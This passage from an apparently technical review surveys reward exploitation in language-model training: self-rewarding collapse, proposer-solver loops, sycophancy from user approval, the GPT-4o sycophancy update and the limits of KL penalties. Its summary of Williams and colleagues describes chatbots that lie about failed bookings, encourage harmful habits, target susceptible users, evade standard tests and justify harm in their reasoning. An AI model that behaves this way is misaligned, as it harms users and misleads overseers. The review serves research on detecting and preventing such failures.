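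The formula's predictions are wrong partly because the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the data. This doesn't explain all the errors, because the couplings in the ordinary networks changed much less and those networks still collapsed more often than predicted. Nobody has yet measured these couplings in a pretrained language model, so we can't use the formula to predict whether the limit between 128 and 512 problems would hold for other models.

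Ding also tried a remedy called a *marginal-entropy bonus*, which rewards variety in the answers pooled across a batch. The model can still become certain of its answer to each problem, but it loses reward if its answers to all the problems move towards the same one. The theory predicts that a weight above one half is always enough to stop this common shift. In the simulations, a weight of one half or more prevented collapse with up to 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed near its initial level.

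In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 collapsed with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more. But accuracy with the bonus still fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The network gave both answers equally often and with high confidence, following an arbitrary rule that had little to do with the task. The bonus blocks only the direction that moves every problem towards one answer. A network has other shared directions that move half the problems towards each answer, and the network's answers came to follow the strongest of these. The bonus would also do harm where the correct answers are not evenly balanced.

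### Stronger signals from the same model

A majority vote on final answers ignores how the model reached them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could satisfy such a vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. Their method, CoVo, measures after each intermediate step how likely the model would be to give each of the sampled final answers. A solution scores well if most of its steps already point to its own final answer and it does not switch to that answer late. CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the solutions varied.

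CoVo worked nearly as well as training with true answers, and sometimes better. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct solved 51.2 per cent of a set of maths problems after CoVo and 51.8 per cent after GRPO with true answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 68.2 per cent after CoVo, which was more than after GRPO and more than the 65.4 per cent the untrained model solved with worked examples in its prompt. The training objective includes a KL penalty to the initial model, so these results reflect the reward and the penalty together. They show that a model can learn a good deal from self-generated rewards, but final scores do not show whether longer training would lead to collapse.

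Another approach is to have the model check its own answers, which works best when checking is easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination that works can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. He and colleagues asked a model to solve these puzzles and then judge its own solutions. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the judge, but their accuracy then recovered to above 50 per cent, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

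A model already trained to follow instructions improved from above 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. It worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the corresponding base model worked with only one. The researchers list no KL penalty in the default settings for these experiments.

### When the model also writes the problems

In some systems, the policy also generates its own training problems, so it shapes both the reward and the data. One model acts as both a *proposer* that writes problems and a *solver* that answers them. The proposer receives a higher reward for problems that the solver gets wrong, which is meant to keep the problems difficult as the solver improves.

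Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied what keeps this loop stable. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. The researchers varied three things:

- The solver earned a reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers.
- The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver was wrong, judged either by the real output or by the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
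- A *data gate* was either on or off. When it was on, a problem entered the training set only if the program ran successfully and printed the same thing twice.

A repeat of the experiment used a simple language of 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid program has exactly one answer. Before training, the model scored about 14 per cent on Python and 53 per cent on the simple language.

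| Solver's reward | Proposer judged by | Gate | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | Real output | On | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement | Own claim | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Real output | Own claim | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Agreement | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Agreement | Own claim | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

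Every combination improved with the gate on, including the one that never compared an answer with the real output. With the gate off, all four Python runs collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps their reward was close to 1 while their true accuracy was close to zero. Solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed because the training set filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or display details, so the reward no longer measured skill. In the simple language, which has no such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting level.

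All these runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.01. The penalty did not prevent collapse in runs without the gate, but Pu and colleagues report no runs without the penalty, so we can't tell whether it delayed collapse. We also can't tell whether the gate would prevent collapse indefinitely, because the runs lasted at most 700 steps. The most stable majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, on a smaller model, lasted about 1,000 steps before they failed.

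The result shows that checking the problems can be enough for a model to train safely for several hundred steps, even if nothing checks the answers. But the gate also provides outside information by running each program, so the result doesn't show that a model can train safely on its own judgement alone.

A small leak in the gate caused damage that accuracy scores did not show at first. When rewards were based only on agreement and the proposer's own claims, letting through 5 per cent of the faulty programs widened the gap between reward and true accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate Python problems slipped only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. Accuracy on those problems was still 65.1 per cent with a 20 per cent leak, but fell to 0.4 per cent with a 40 per cent leak. Even then, an average over several types of test was slightly above its starting level, so a broad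 benchmark would not have shown the failure.

On Python without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer was judged by real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner problems, on which the solver can more easily reach a false consensus. In the simple language, however, the final score was higher with the proposer judged by real outputs (38 per cent) than with the one judged by its own claims (18 per cent), so the effect may depend on the task.

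The gated runs also eventually stopped improving because the model ran out of useful new problems to write. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of its proposals entered the training set. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead.

### Collapse with an outside grader

Performance can also rise and then collapse when the reward comes from outside the model, so this pattern alone does not prove that a self-supplied reward is the cause. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models on programming tasks with an external grader that marked each solution right or wrong. In one run, Qwen-2.5-7B went from solving 25 per cent of the tasks to 81 per cent in 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. Shorter runs with other random seeds and a smaller model showed the same pattern. Lin reports that a KL-style constraint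 did not prevent the collapse, and neither did a penalty on changing weights that earlier training had made important.

Stopping early worked better. Lin trained the 7B model in ten successive runs of up to 20 steps, starting each run from the best version in the previous one and setting its length based on when that version had peaked. The final model solved 22.2 per cent of the tasks on average over three seeds, compared with 11.8 per cent for the same training without early stopping. GRPO reached 20.7 per cent without early stopping, but still lost about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of each run.

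Early stopping depends on a reliable measure of accuracy, which the grader provided. In majority-vote training, the reward keeps rising during the collapse, so it can't show when to stop, but a small set of problems with known answers could.

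## What happens when the policy can change the human feedback it learns from?

Human ratings come from outside the model, unlike a majority vote among the model's own answers, but the policy can still influence them in two ways. It can change the people who give the ratings, as Alice's assistant did when it soothed her worries about her diet. It can also change which answers people rate, and therefore the data engineers use to retrain the reward model.

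In simulations, retraining the reward model on fresh ratings reduces over-optimisation as long as the raters' standards stay the same. If the policy has changed those standards, the new reward model learns the changed ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight training objectives for that situation and found that each either permits unwanted influence or can rule out almost everything useful.

### Whose approval should count?

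Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ to the usual Markov decision process to represent everything that affects a person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. "Maximise the reward" then doesn't specify which θ's reward function should score each step. This doesn't matter if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach. If no such policy exists, they call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

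In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores zero. If each step counts as Bob scores it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

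so it pays to convert him whenever H is above 2. If Bob's final self scores everything, it pays even when H is 1. If his initial self scores everything, the system leaves him alone, but a Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist at the start would stay one. Should he later lose interest, the system would convert him back.

The eight objectives differ in whose judgement they use:

| Objective | Who scores each step | Main weakness |
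|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that natural course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
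| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how their standards develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Permits influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set of standards that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every set of standards the person could reach must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

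Scoring by a fixed set of standards can still give a system an incentive to influence the person, as another example shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward by his initial standards will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though that life scores −10 per step by the standards he then holds.

Existing methods resemble some of the worse objectives in the table. Recommenders trained on clicks use something close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Standard training on human preferences is closer to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already influenced them.

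Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will always choose it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon also gives slow forms of influence time to increase total reward. If changing a person lowers reward by 100 points once and then raises it by 1 point per step, the change reduces total reward over 50 steps but increases it over 200. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person with two possible sets of standards, where the change is irreversible and every action has a predictable result. If the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than any policy can achieve without it, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough.

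These examples are tiny and assume that the designers know exactly how a person's standards respond, but they still prove that each objective can fail. Not knowing how people respond would only make choosing an objective harder. The mathematics alone can't settle which influence is acceptable because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the influence can look desirable when the same numbers as in Bob's case are attached to a different story. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

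### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is the user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the current model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated the conversations, and the researchers trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need comparisons between answers. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts.

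There were four kinds of conversation:

- Some users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, in something like a therapy session. The model learned to encourage them.
- Others asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more of them went ahead.
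- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore reduced the share of such users in the therapy conversations to as little as 2 per cent. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2 per cent and behaved well with everyone else. It could also distinguish the two groups by other cues.

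The cues let the model give harmful answers only to susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains g points with them but loses l points with anyone else. A model that cannot tell users apart gains reward on average from harmful answers only if g is more than 49 times l, while a model that can tell them apart gains reward whenever g is above zero. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

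Targeting susceptible users also makes the harmful behaviour harder to detect. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would include none of them about 13 per cent of the time. Standard tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and toxic language often showed no change even when all users had rewarded harm. When only 2 per cent had, the tests showed no difference from the original model.

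The researchers tried two remedies, one of which was mixing in standard safety data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. It improved the scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

Filtering worked better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

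Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard. When asked to reason before answering, a trained model almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

The users were simulated, and the researchers chose the 2 per cent figure as a setting rather than as an estimate of how many people reward harmful answers. Most of the simulated raters also never changed. In the therapy and political conversations, the same program rated a single answer by the same standards in every round, so the model exploited weaknesses already present in a fixed reward function. Only the advice conversations let the model alter a user's later ratings, by changing what the user did, and the researchers call that set-up unrealistic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that approval is easy to exploit, but much weaker evidence about how readily a model would learn to change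 the people who give it.

### Approval from real users

Companies have since reported similar, milder problems with real feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love Reactions". Messages that had received this reaction often ended with an affectionate goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 per cent of responses before this training, in 2.0 per cent after training with a moderate weight on the reactions, and in 2.8 per cent after training with a high weight. Only the high-weight model began to repeat "bye" within a response.

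*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which studies chat models in production, found a likely reason. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tend to rate the final answer but not clarifying questions, so a model that predicts thumbs-up favours long answers over questions. In a small study, predicted approval agreed well with the developers' usual reward model, but the developers judged it unsuitable as a direct training reward and now use it only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

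*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues instead that direct feedback is harder to exploit than a reward model because it reflects what users really prefer. In live tests, training on direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610 per cent, while training on a reward model raised it by 0.537 per cent. Direct feedback does remove the errors that a learned model adds. But watch time would also rise if the recommender had changed what people want to watch, so these tests cannot rule out Bob's problem.

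*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over several periods, whereas the Love Reactions work predicted one immediate reaction. This more informative signal might help designers notice which behaviour a policy is exploiting, and they can then reward or penalise that behaviour separately.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

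The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Within days, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

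Changes to a reward that are harmless individually can cause harm together. In an invented example, suppose the total reward is (1 − w) times a main score plus w times an approval score. A candid answer has a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns more reward when w is above one third. If w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.1, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead.

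OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. In a trial with a small number of users, the update did well on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It also did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had responded well.

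The posts show that the update made the model more sycophantic, that its training included a new reward from user ratings, and that trial users liked the result, but not how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, and it says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. Its earlier post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of training, so anything new in April was in how the company used that data. The posts also don't show that the model changed anyone's standards, since a fixed reward that slightly favoured agreeable answers would have been enough to cause the sycophancy.

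### Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers

A reward model can go out of date even when people's standards stay fixed, because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those that people compared. To address this, *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) repeatedly collects ratings of the new policy's answers, retrains the reward model, and trains the policy again.

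Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works over four rounds. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating this kind of training, and a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on the results. They then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against the smaller model for 6,000 steps of PPO. Over-optimisation appeared as a gap between the two reward models' scores.

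The gap shrank with each round, although the gains diminished after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at large distances when the policy had restarted from the base policy each time. The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy, since at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02 points.

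The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Using everything worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
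| Starting policy | Base policy, previous round's policy, or a blend | The base policy was most reliable |

Keeping all the data probably helps for two reasons. A larger dataset makes the reward model more accurate, which is Wolf and colleagues' explanation. Old data may also stop earlier errors from returning. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers. The policy starts writing them, the gold model gives them low scores, and the next reward model corrects the error. If the policy then stops writing long answers and the engineers discard the old comparisons, the latest data won't prevent the error from returning.

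With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to keeping all the data by the fourth round.

The starting policy mattered because over-optimisation was hard to undo. Runs that continued from the previous policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then the policy's answers had become less varied, so later training had fewer different answers to learn from. Blending the previous policy's weights with the weights it had started from gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

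Restarting from the base policy avoids inheriting those mistakes, but it also discards everything the previous policy learned, apart from what the reward model has absorbed, so each round's new policy has to relearn the rest in the same 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues expect that blending might catch up over more rounds, especially with larger reward models.

In the blended and continued runs, the KL penalty was also measured from the new starting point, so both the start and the reference policy changed. The penalty was so weak that the start probably mattered more.

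In all of this, the gold model applied the same standards to every answer in every round, so the small models had a fixed target to approach. Real people, however, disagree with one another and may get used to the style of the model they rate.

### Updating the judge at every step

Even with four rounds of retraining, the reward model stays frozen for thousands of steps at a time. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updates it along with the policy throughout training. The task is maths, and the reward model takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution as input.

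When they kept this reward model frozen, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached about 58 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, then fell below 52 per cent after about step 120. The training reward meanwhile jumped to nearly 1, a sign that the policy had found wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. When they updated the reward model together with the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05 per cent.

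Each update to the judge works as follows:

1. Choose one of the policy's solutions that a rule-based checker accepts as matching the reference answer.
2. Have a language model rewrite that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and confirm with the checker that the answer is wrong.
3. Train the judge to give the original a higher score than the rewritten version.

The checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong solution. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct (96 per cent), so the solutions it accepts are reliable positive examples. It recognised only 63 per cent of all the correct solutions, because it often fails to read answers in unusual formats. The judge can give credit to correct solutions that the checker would miss.

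The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far the frozen run fell, but they all show a large loss, so the run did collapse. The results table lists its MATH500 score as 29.70 per cent, well below the figure in the discussion of the training curve. The table also gives an average of 38.91 per cent over five test sets, but its entries average about 29.2 per cent.

Training with the checker alone as the reward reached 57.55 per cent, and joint updating solved only two or three more problems out of 500. The updates did make a learned judge safe to train against on this task, where a reliable checker already existed.

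The judge's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7 per cent throughout joint training, barely above the 89.4 per cent before the updates began. A judge can thus score well on a standard test and still be easy to exploit, because training pushes the policy towards answers the judge misjudges. The updates helped by correcting the judge on answers the current policy was producing.

### Where the corrections come from

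A simple calculation shows why the source of the new labels matters. Suppose the judge overrates some kind of answer by x points, and each update moves its score a fraction α of the way to the label. If the labels are correct, the error becomes (1 − α)x. If the labels are the judge's own scores, they contain the same error, and x doesn't change however often the judge trains. If a share c of the labels comes from outside and the rest from the judge, the average error after an update is

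(1 − αc)x.

With α = 0.5, the error halves in one update when every label comes from outside, but takes about 14 updates to halve when only a tenth of the labels do. The policy may find new errors to exploit during those updates.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, tested a case with very little outside evidence. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote factual questions, answered them using a search tool, and judged the answers. It received more reward for writing a question when its verdicts on several answers to that question were divided, which was meant to favour questions of medium difficulty.

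If the judge wasn't trained too, this worked only until the third cycle. The question-writer then began to produce questions that were too hard or had no answer, and the judge's verdicts on them became almost random. Verdicts are most divided when "right" and "wrong" are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.33 nats when nine verdicts in ten agree. Unanswerable questions therefore earned the highest reward, and the model stopped getting better at answering.

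Training the judge on data from the loop greatly reduced the problem and let the model improve for longer, but progress still levelled off. Adding real data in the third cycle, equal to 1 per cent of a standard training set, raised the final accuracy further.

Self-generated data helped more than we would expect from the calculation. One possible reason is that the search tool retrieved passages from Wikipedia, so the loop was not fully closed. Sun and colleagues also describe the judge's training labels both as its own earlier scores and as the results of rule-based checks, so it's unclear how much of the correction came from outside the loop.

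It also matters whether human raters are still independent of the policy. Suppose Bob rates the system's suggestions after it has shown him conspiracy theories for months. All the labels come from outside the model, so c is 1 and the reward model's error shrinks quickly. But that error is measured against what Bob approves of now, and he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can happen with periodic retraining in general, because once a system has locked in someone's preferences, asking the person again may only confirm them.

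## When does a KL penalty fail to prevent reward exploitation?

A KL penalty needs no fresh ratings. Its purpose is to keep the policy where the reward function is accurate.

A small KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't guarantee that a policy won't exploit its reward. The reward may contain rare but very large errors, the reference policy may allow behaviour that its designers would never accept, or small changes in behaviour may add up over many steps. A penalty that could otherwise work may also fail because its weight is too low.

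### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Suppose a reward model overrates a few outputs by 10,000 points, and a policy learns to produce one of them once in every 1,000 answers. Its average reward rises by 10. If the reference produces such outputs with probability q and nothing else changes, the divergence is about

0.001 ln(0.001/q).

The KL divergence needed to exploit reward errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. Suppose a policy gains 10 points from reward errors of 10,000 that occur once in 1,000 answers. If the reference produces an error above x with probability x⁻², a power-law tail, then the probability of an error above 10,000 is 10⁻⁸ and the divergence is about 0.01 nats. If the probability is e⁻ˣ, an exponential tail, then it is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for errors above 10,000 and the divergence is about 10 nats. The policy could gain the same 10 points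 from errors of a million, once in 100,000 answers. The divergence would then be only 0.00015 nats with the power law, but still about 10 with the exponential.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for *heavy-tailed* rewards, meaning rewards whose distribution has a tail that shrinks more slowly than every exponential. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any chosen reward and any chosen divergence above zero, some policy has a higher average reward and stays within that divergence. No value of β prevents this, because the total Z in the formula for the best penalised policy is infinite. If the true quality of the answers is light-tailed, its average hardly changes when the divergence is small, so almost all of the gain in reward comes from error in the reward.

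The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A learner that reinforces only what it samples would need about 100 million samples to come across an output with probability 10⁻⁸ by chance, unless smaller errors gradually led it there.

A KL penalty works much better when the reward error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that the quality of the policy that maximises the penalised reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality is also light-tailed and is unbounded. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed under the reference, with variances of 1 and 4. At β = 0.5, the best policy raises average quality by 2 and average error by 8, and its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats. Quality makes up only a fifth of the measured gain, but average quality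 keeps rising as β falls.

Independence is hard to relax. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is normal with variance 1, and errors occur only in answers whose quality lies between −1 and 1, where they average zero and have a variance of 4. Choosing answers with ever higher rewards then favours middling answers with large errors, and average quality levels off. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but these numbers imply 1.)

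Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings that this model scored unusually highly. Producing the best one in 1 per cent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it would be a very poor exploit.

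These measurements make the heavy-tailed case look unlikely for those two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. They don't support the optimistic theorem either, because errors in real reward models probably depend on quality.

Designers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward. A reward of 0 or 1 for a maths answer is already bounded. But bounding can distort a task where extreme outcomes matter. If a trading program were rewarded with clipped profits, all losses beyond the clipping limit would receive the same reward.

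### A reference that only imitates a trusted policy

For a language model, the reference policy usually starts as a network trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy's closeness to such a predictor is weak evidence that it acts like those people. Training the predictor keeps KL(trusted ‖ reference) small, where "trusted" is the policy of the people being predicted. The penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ reference) small, but neither constraint limits KL(policy ‖ trusted), which can be infinite.

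Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the predictor's data includes 10,000 occasions when they could have taken it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard Bayesian estimate, still gives the action a probability of 1 in 10,002 on the next occasion. A policy that then takes the action with certainty has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the predictor, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

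A new situation leaves the predictor with less evidence and more possibilities to keep open. Cohen and colleagues formalise this with an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave.
2. Add a clause that switches to a high-reward policy once some event E has happened for the first time. If the clause takes 50 bits, the new hypothesis starts with 2⁻⁵⁰ of the original's weight.
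3. Until E happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights.
4. When E happens, the predictor still gives the high-reward policy at least about that share of its belief. A learner can therefore adopt the policy for at most 50 ln 2, or about 35 nats, over its whole future.

This matters if very high reward indicates bad behaviour, as it does when an agent can seize control of its own reward signal. More training data helps only by ruling out simple candidates for the event E, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining candidate grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe divergence therefore grows just as slowly.

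No real predictor works this way, so the researchers tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and a trained policy played the teacher. The policy earned more reward when a classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The untrained model served as the reference. With every fixed β they tried, the penalty either became negligible once the policy found a high-reward strategy or stopped the policy from learning. They instead built the policy so that its total divergence from the reference could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

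The teacher learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and when both sides were silent, many replies fit within the 256-token limit. The teacher used most of its KL budget to start this pattern, after which the reference model assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more empty replies.

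When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Average divergence per token can therefore understate how far a policy's behaviour has moved from the reference.

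A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent in this way even less often, though they did not measure it. If so, the policy is further from real teachers than from the predictor. The experiment shows that a policy can steer a predictor into simple, unhelpful behaviour with only a small KL divergence, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

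One proposed remedy is a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of how trusted people act. If three such models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the reference gives it 0, which forbids it. The reference's probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder becomes the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the reference never gives an action more probability than the people do, so any limit on the system's divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the people's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this reference for a large model.

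### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Over many steps, a policy's actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and a new policy has a 1 per cent chance. The divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the new policy has a 63 per cent chance of having made the mistake, compared with 10 per cent for the reference policy.

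*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this pattern in a simulator of diabetes care whose measured reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares the two policies' occupancies, here scaled to add up to 1, instead of their action probabilities.

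They also replace KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1,

which penalises outputs that are rare under the reference much more heavily. In the power-law example above, the KL divergence was 0.01 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. The change in average reward can never exceed √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. A chi-squared limit therefore contains even heavy-tailed errors, as long as that standard deviation is finite.

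Their main theorem concerns a measured reward that has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference visits. Let G be the gain in measured reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

(1/r) [ G − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where χ² compares the two occupancies. The new policy must not go anywhere that the reference never goes. Suppose r = 0.6 and G = 1. At χ² = 1, the smallest divergence that allows such a gain, true reward rises by at least 0.33. At χ² = 4, the bound is −1, so the policy could be much worse than the reference.

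Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five tasks where training on the measured reward alone lowered the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
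| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

A KL penalty on actions prevented the disasters but barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. A chi-squared penalty on actions did no better, so most of the difference there comes from penalising occupancy rather than actions. The chatbot answers once and stops, so its action and occupancy distances are the same. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 on that task, which is less than the variation between KL runs.

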